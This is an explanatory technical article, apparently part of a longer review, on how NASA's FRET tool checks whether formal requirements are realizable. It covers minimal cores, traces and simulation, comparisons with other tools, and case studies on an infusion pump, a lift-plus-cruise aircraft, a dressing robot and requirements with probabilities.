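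FRET computes a counterexample trace like this for each core. A trace shows one run that gets stuck, including the outputs that the system chose. A different controller might choose other outputs, and the environment might then need other inputs to make it violate the requirements. A full explanation is a counterstrategy, which gives the environment's next input for every way that the system might respond. Könighofer and colleagues also look for a countertrace, a single sequence of inputs that makes every controller fail, but it does not always exist. For example, a requirement that an output always equal the next input is unrealizable, because a controller cannot know the next input in advance. It has no countertrace, because for any fixed sequence of inputs, some sequence of outputs is correct.

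### The chord diagram and the simulator

FRET displays the cores of a component as conflicts in a chord diagram. The requirements lie along one side of a circle and the conflicts along the other, and coloured lines connect each requirement to the conflicts it belongs to. Selecting a conflict hides the unrelated lines, moves its requirements to the top of the table and displays its trace. The diagram also helps with planning a repair, because changing a single requirement can make the component realizable only if that requirement has a line to every conflict.

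The simulator plots a trace as signals over time and shows the ticks at which each requirement holds. Users can change the inputs and watch the results update. In the team's experience, a single trace was not enough to understand how requirements interact, so they adapted the simulator for diagnosis by letting it handle numerical expressions, display several requirements at once, and import and export traces. Katis and colleagues describe two case studies but no test with users, so it is unclear how much faster or more accurately engineers repair requirements with these displays.

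### What really conflicts in the infusion pump

People can easily misdiagnose a conflict by reading the requirements, as happened with the infusion pump. In 2015, Gacek and colleagues checked the contract of the pump's infusion manager, the component that sets the rate at which a patient receives a painkiller. The check took 0.2 seconds and returned "unrealizable". The tool's older consistency check had missed the problem. Gacek and colleagues blamed a clash between two of the twelve requirements, labeled G1 and G7 in the 2022 paper.

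G1 limits the pump to a fixed range of modes and sets the flow rate to zero in modes 0 and 1. G7 applies when the alarm system detects a severe hazard. Its English version forbids any flow above the "keep vein open" rate, a slow flow that stops the line from clotting. Zero flow would satisfy that limit, but the formal version required the flow to equal that rate. If that rate is above zero, G1 and G7 would require different flow rates in mode 0 or 1 during a severe hazard.

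Katis and colleagues rewrote the 12 requirements as 26 for FRET, mainly because they replaced one numerical mode variable with eight Boolean ones. They split G1 into a requirement that the pump always be in some mode and two others, G1₂ and G1₃, which set the flow to zero in mode 0 and mode 1. Further requirements prevent the pump from being in two modes at once. They used Kind 2 to show that the new version was equivalent to the original, so the rewriting did not cause the difference in the diagnosis.

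FRET found eight minimal cores, but the pair G1 and G7 was not one of them. The pump's mode is an output, and these two requirements don't force the pump into mode 0 or 1, so a controller can satisfy both by never entering either mode, however many alarms the environment sends. The conflict also needs G11, which forces the pump into mode 1 for certain inputs. If those inputs arrive during a severe alarm, G1₃ requires zero flow while G7 requires the "keep vein open" rate.

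Gacek and colleagues were right that the contract was unrealizable and that G1 and G7 were involved. But their explanation left out G11, so an engineer relying on it would not have asked whether the pump should enter mode 1 during a severe alarm. The explanation also did not show that there were eight cores to resolve.

In another case from the same paper, two requirements conflicted on their own. A flight control component had to set an actuator's gain to 1 if its data link had failed, and to 0 if the data link had declared the component itself failed. Both conditions are inputs, so the component cannot avoid them the way the pump can avoid a mode.

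### What other tools offer

Several other tools check requirements for realizability. Spectra and RATSY are academic tools for reactive synthesis, SpeAR and AGREE come from Collins Aerospace, and EARS-CTRL analyzes requirements written in a set of sentence templates called EARS. The 2022 comparison by Katis and colleagues puts FRET's position roughly as follows:

| Tool | Unbounded numbers | Liveness | Minimal cores | Further help with a failure |
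|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRET | yes | no | yes | traces and simulation |
| Spectra | no | yes | yes | counterstrategies and repairs |
| RATSY | no | yes | yes | counterstrategies, played as a game |
| SpeAR | yes | no | no | – |
| AGREE | yes | no | no | traces |
| EARS-CTRL | no | no | no | – |

SpeAR and AGREE use JKind's older inductive algorithm, so they can report realizable requirements as unrealizable. They also don't provide cores, so users have to work out the cause from the requirements, as Gacek and colleagues did with the infusion pump in AGREE.

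Spectra and RATSY can explain a failure more fully than FRET, but only for systems with finitely many states. According to *Spectra* (2019), the tool highlights a core in the editor, and users can generate a counterstrategy, simulate it step by step, or view a much smaller summary of it. In RATSY, the user plays as the system against a counterstrategy and always loses, which is meant to show why no controller can win. Computing a core first makes this game easier. In tests by Könighofer and colleagues, it shrank the specification by 90% on average and raised the share of cases with a countertrace from 60% to 80%.

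RATSY also uses the diagnosis for requirements that are realizable but wrong. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a controller that decides when two hungry philosophers may eat. In a simulated run, the controller lets one of them eat poisoned food. The user corrects the run, and RATSY turns the correction into a new guarantee that nobody eats if the food is always poisoned. This makes the specification unrealizable, and the cores show that the new guarantee conflicts with each of the two rules that a hungry philosopher must eventually eat. The user can then add an exception for poisoned food to both rules.

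Maoz and Shalom built a faster search, QuickCore, on top of Spectra. It works on GR(1) specifications, whose guarantees restrict the initial state or single steps, or require something to happen infinitely often. QuickCore first removes as many of the "infinitely often" guarantees as it can, which makes the remaining checks much faster. On student-written robot specifications that took delta debugging more than 100 seconds, QuickCore took about 1.5% as long, but it was often slower on those that delta debugging finished in less than a tenth of a second. FRET would gain little from removing these guarantees first, because its checks do not support liveness requirements like these.

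Their other algorithm, Punch, finds all the cores and does not depend on GR(1). After finding one core, it tests which of its members belong to every core, then skips any search that leaves those members out. Maoz and Shalom found six cores in a specification for a three-floor lift. The only guarantee in all six was that the lift must not move up without a request, so changing any other single guarantee could not make the specification realizable. Punch works with any check in which adding requirements cannot turn a failure into a pass, so it could in principle be used with FRET's check.

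### Suggesting assumptions

Katis and colleagues planned to extend FRET to recommend environment assumptions that would resolve a conflict. Neither NASA's page for the current version, FRET 3.0, nor Mavridou's release note, *Announcing NASA’s Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) v3.0!*, mentions this feature. The page lists conflict detection, and the release note adds probabilistic requirements, automatic test generation and an improved simulator.

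Methods for finding such assumptions exist for finite-state specifications. Some first exclude a minimal set of the environment's moves, then require the environment to make certain other moves often enough. For the autopilot, a tool might produce the assumption that `standby` and `supported` are never true together while the sensor data is good. That would make FSM-006 and FSM-007 compatible, but the caveat about the mixer's double button press applies here too.

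## What the check has found and missed in use

Most of the requirements discussed so far came from finished projects or published test problems, but the FRET team checked the requirements for a lift-plus-cruise aircraft while still writing them. Some of the most useful results were unexpected "realizable" verdicts. The aircraft is an electric design that takes off and lands on lifting rotors and cruises on its wings, with a propeller at the rear. Its engineers were concerned about the transition between these two ways of flying.

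### A realizable set with requirements missing

The team's first study, in 2022, covered eleven requirements for the aircraft's hover, transitional and forward modes. One of them puts the aircraft into transitional mode if the previous mode was hover and the ground speed is above 15 knots. The first check produced counterexamples that made no sense, because they violated a requirement at the first step. The requirements for changing modes referred to the previous mode, but the first step has none. The operator for "previous" left the value undefined there, so the solver could choose any value. The team introduced versions of the operator that take a starting value, and FRET then took about eight seconds to find the eleven requirements realizable.

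The team planted contradictions to test how much that verdict meant. In one experiment, they required the aircraft to fly faster than 30 knots in hover mode and left out LPC01, the requirement to start in hover mode. Unexpectedly, the set was realizable. The mode is an output, so a controller could satisfy every requirement by never entering hover mode, much as the infusion pump could avoid two of its modes. When the team restored LPC01, the set became unrealizable, and the minimal core included LPC01.

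Pressburger and colleagues met a more serious gap when they wrote requirements for the landing. They worked part-time for eight months, in regular meetings with the researchers who were designing the controls, and started from a diagram rather than from written requirements. It showed four lift modes: wing-borne (WB), semi-wing-borne (SWB), semi-thrust-borne (STB) and thrust-borne (TB), in which the rotors alone control the aircraft. Each change of mode became a requirement like this one, shown with the airspeed variable renamed:

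```
upon lift_mode = WB & airspeed <= 90 the vehicle shall
    at the next timepoint satisfy lift_mode = SWB
```

The first set of these requirements was realizable, but FRET's example run for it looked like this:

| Step | Airspeed (knots) | Lift mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | WB |
| 1 | 120.25 | TB |
| 2 | 110.25 | STB |
| 3 | 111.5 | SWB |
| 4 | 103.5 | WB |
| 5 | 100 | SWB |
| 6 | 90.25 | SWB |

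At about 120 knots, the aircraft went straight from wing-borne to thrust-borne flight. No requirement ruled this out. The requirement above applies only at 90 knots or less, and the set did not restrict the mode when no change was due. The set needed "stay" requirements, which keep the aircraft in its current mode until a condition for leaving it holds.

The verdict alone could not have exposed this, because removing a requirement never makes a realizable set unrealizable, so no realizability check can detect a missing one. NASA's project page presents conflict detection as a way to help ensure that requirements are "complete and correct", but here the help came from the example run. The team added this feature to FRET and JKind because it kept needing to find out why a set was realizable. The feature follows one run through the set of viable states that the solver has already computed. One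 sensible run doesn't rule out strange ones. For state machines, Pressburger and colleagues give a direct test of completeness, which requires that the conditions for leaving and for staying in each state together cover every possible case.

The stay requirements were hard to word. The obvious version begins "when lift_mode = WB & airspeed > 90", but "when" applies only at the step where its condition becomes true, so it would hold the aircraft in wing-borne mode for just one more step. Two other versions work:

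```
the vehicle shall always satisfy
    if preBool(false, lift_mode = WB & airspeed > 90)
    then lift_mode = WB

upon lift_mode = WB & airspeed > 90 the vehicle shall
    until lift_mode = WB & airspeed <= 90 satisfy lift_mode = WB
```

`preBool` returns the value an expression had one step earlier, or false at the first step. The team used the model checker NuSMV to show that the two versions are equivalent, yet the realizability analysis took 15 to 100 times longer with the second version. The team was still looking for the cause. An engineer whose check times out could therefore try an equivalent wording of the requirements before giving up on them.

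### Ten ticks, eleven ticks and flying backwards

With the stay requirements in place, Pressburger and colleagues added a deadline that the aircraft must be in thrust-borne mode within 10 ticks. The aircraft starts at 120 knots and can change its airspeed by at most 10 knots per tick. The requirements were unrealizable with this deadline but realizable with 11 ticks. In the example run, the aircraft takes 10 ticks to slow to 20 knots, the highest ground speed at which it may enter thrust-borne mode, and one more to change mode.

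The environment played no part in these verdicts, because wind speed was the only input and none of the requirements so far mentioned it. "Realizable" therefore meant only "consistent". Airspeed, ground speed and the switch to hover control were all outputs. The team had first declared hover control an input, and the set was unrealizable because the environment could leave it off forever. But in the design, either a pilot or an automated system may operate that switch. If a pilot does, the "realizable" verdict relies on the pilot's cooperation, because it treats the pilot as part of the system.

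The team then added wind to the requirements, defining ground speed as airspeed plus wind speed and assuming a wind of at most 30 knots in either direction. They expected the set to be unrealizable, since a 30-knot tailwind would keep the ground speed above 20 knots. After about a minute, the check returned "realizable". In the example run, the aircraft cancelled the wind by flying backwards, at a negative airspeed. The real aircraft can fly backwards only slowly, to make small corrections while landing.

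Once the team required the airspeed to be at least zero, the set of requirements was unrealizable, even with 16 ticks. Limiting the wind to 20 knots made it realizable within 13 ticks. This matches the arithmetic, since with a 20-knot tailwind the airspeed has to fall to zero, which takes 12 ticks, and the change of mode takes one more. The result now applies only to landings in winds of up to 20 knots.

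The team generated monitors, programs that detect violations while a system runs, from three of the requirements, including the wind assumption, and tried them in a flight simulator. The wind monitor used the original 30-knot limit, so a 25-knot wind would not trigger it, even though the team had not shown the landing to be realizable at that wind speed. The monitor also kept reporting a violation after the wind had dropped, because FRET's past-time formula requires the wind to have been within the limit at every step so far. The team worked around this with a reset button.

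Pressburger and colleagues found that minimal cores could be hard to interpret, because a core may leave out a requirement that gives the others their meaning, such as the one that limits the lift mode to its four values. A trace for that core can then contain a mode that doesn't exist. Sometimes the team could find the cause from the list of requirements in the core, without a trace. The team also ended up with several versions of many requirements, and had to leave FRET to test whether two versions were equivalent. However, it could express the whole control schedule in FRETish, and it wrote 26 of the 53 requirements with its new templates for state machines. FRET's older template came from a set of requirements that were neither realizable nor complete.

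### A robot that helps people dress

In *Plenty to FRET About*, Gunjari Chakraborty and three colleagues at the University of Manchester tried the check on a very different system, a dressing robot. They began with 146 requirements from a hazard analysis of the robot. Over ten weeks and about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot, they turned these into 117 distinct FRETish requirements, splitting some that contained several obligations and merging others that imposed the same one. The study comes from outside NASA, though Marie Farrell, one of the four, also helped develop FRET's probabilistic extension.

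The researchers sorted the requirements into six categories of human-robot teamwork and checked each category separately with Kind 2:

| Category | Requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and risk mitigation | 42 | four connected components unrealizable at the first step, two timeouts, one solver crash |
| Communication and decision support | 35 | errors at the first step, and conflicts among three requirements |
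| Team capabilities and authority | 20 | three errors at the first step, several timeouts |
| Control and coordination | 10 | several errors at the first step |
| Information sharing and awareness | 9 | no problems found |
| Team performance monitoring | 1 | no problems found |

The researchers attribute the errors at the first step to missing assumptions about how the robot starts. Under one requirement, for example, the robot must pass an internal validation before anyone confirms that it has identified a garment. If the confirmation is an input, the environment can send it at the first step, when no earlier validation is possible. The robot can meet the requirement from the second step on by passing the validation at the first. So the requirement needs only an assumption that no confirmation arrives at the start. The researchers left a proper description of the initial state for later.

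Checking by category can also miss conflicts, because teamwork categories, unlike connected components, can share state variables. For example, a single hazard led to three requirements about confirming a command, validating it and preventing unsafe commands. They fell into three categories, so the solver never checked them together. Even if all six categories had passed, the whole set might not have been realizable.

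The conflicts in the communication category involve these two requirements, given here in plain English, and a third, S03_b, which is the same as S02 except that it applies when background noise is overpowering:

- **C02_a:** Whenever there is ambiguity or risk, the robot must confirm the command immediately.
- **S02:** Whenever a spoken command is incomplete, the robot must, with probability above 0.9, use several channels of communication before it confirms the command.

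In FRETish, "whenever" is a newer kind of condition, which applies a requirement at every step where the condition holds. If a spoken command is both incomplete and ambiguous, C02_a requires the robot to confirm it in the same step, which leaves no time for what S02 requires first. The researchers proposed to revise C02_a by giving it the same ending as S02:

```
whenever ambiguity_present | risk_present Robot shall
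    before confirm_command satisfy use_multiple_modalities
```

They repeated the check after this change but did not report the result. FRET's formula for "before" suggests that the three requirements would now pass together, but for the wrong reason. The formula requires `confirm_command` to be false at any step where the requirement applies, and "whenever" makes it apply at every step with ambiguity or risk. Taken literally, the revised requirement forbids confirmation at the same steps where the old one required it. A robot that never confirmed any command would satisfy all three requirements, just as an aircraft that never hovered satisfied the contradictory hover requirements.

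Published accounts of using FRET often don't include the realizability check. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues review four projects, on an aircraft engine controller, a lung ventilator, an inspection rover and a robotic arm that grasps spent rocket stages, but report no realizability results. The check would have been of little use for the rover and the arm, because 30 of their 48 requirements use "eventually" and have no scope, and a safety check can't find violations of such requirements. In the grasping project, monitors on the running system exposed errors in the requirements instead. The dressing robot's requirements suit the check better because only seven of the 117 use "eventually", explicitly or by default.

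### Requirements with probabilities

S02 contains a probability because nobody can expect a robot to understand people every time. The same problem arises with learned components, such as neural networks that interpret camera images, and with imperfect sensors generally. For such systems, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, added a probability field to FRETish. One of their examples comes from the aerospace company RTX, where `q_k` stands for an aircraft or other obstacle intruding on the runway:

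```
whenever q_k RunwayIntrusionDetector shall
    with probability > 0.9999 within 10 ticks
    satisfy incursionDetected
```

FRET translates this into a probabilistic temporal logic, PCTL*:

```
P>=1[ G( q_k => P>0.9999[ F<=10 incursionDetected ] ) ]
```

G means "at every step" and F<=10 means "within 10 steps". The inner P limits the probability of a timely detection, counted from a step with an intrusion. The field comes right before the timing so that the limit applies only to the response. If the limit applied to the whole sentence, a requirement whose condition rarely arose could meet a high limit even if the response always failed.

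The new field and "whenever" together raised the number of formula templates from 160 to 560. The team gathered 391 requirements from publications, a public benchmark collection and RTX, and could express 334 of them. Most of the rest needed time limits or nesting that FRETish already lacked, such as an event between 0.5 and 2 time units from now. To test the translation, the team compared its formulas with expected results on more than 7,000 randomly generated models. The tests caught a mistake in formulas for modes that never end, where the formula had imposed no restriction.

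The realizability check does not yet support probabilistic requirements. According to *Plenty to FRET About*, it removes the probability and checks what remains, which affected ten of the dressing robot's 117 requirements. Neither study determines how this affects the verdicts, though some of the effects follow from the logic.

S02 and the RTX example set a lower limit on probability, and removing that limit makes a requirement stricter. A system that responds on every run also responds with probability above 0.9, however likely each input is. So if a set of requirements has only lower limits, a "realizable" result also holds for the original requirements, but an "unrealizable" result may be a false alarm. Suppose a detector must report an intrusion within 10 ticks with probability at least 0.9, and must report nothing while its camera is blocked. Without the probability, the requirements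 are unrealizable because the camera could be blocked for all 10 ticks. With it, the detector may meet both requirements if a blocked camera nearly always clears in time. Checking this would require the probability of a lasting blockage, but an assumption in FRET can only allow or exclude a sequence of inputs.

FRETish also permits upper limits on probability, but neither verdict carries over to requirements that use them. For example, a network may be required to become full within two time units with probability below 0.1. Removing the probability leaves a requirement that the network does become full within that time. An engineer can avoid this by setting a lower limit on the opposite outcome, requiring the network to stay below capacity for two time units with probability above 0.9.

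The conflicts of S02 and S03_b with C02_a appear to be real, although the lower limits in S02 and S03_b mean they could in principle have been false alarms. When a command is both incomplete and ambiguous, C02_a makes the robot confirm it at that same step. The robot can then no longer use other channels first, so the probability of satisfying S02 from that step is zero. The same holds for S03_b when there is too much noise. The conflicts therefore remain when the probabilities are restored, as long as these conditions can occur together.

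A "realizable" verdict is less informative for learned components than the logic suggests, because the definition of realizability assumes that the system reads every input correctly before it responds. If `q_k` is an input, a detector that copies its value satisfies the RTX requirement on every run. The check would pass however poor the cameras were, even though the requirement sets a limit of 0.9999 because a real detector has to infer the intrusion from images. RTX instead used its formulas to check a probabilistic model of its perception system with the model checker PRISM. That can show whether a particular design reaches the limit, but it requires a design and estimates of how often its parts fail.
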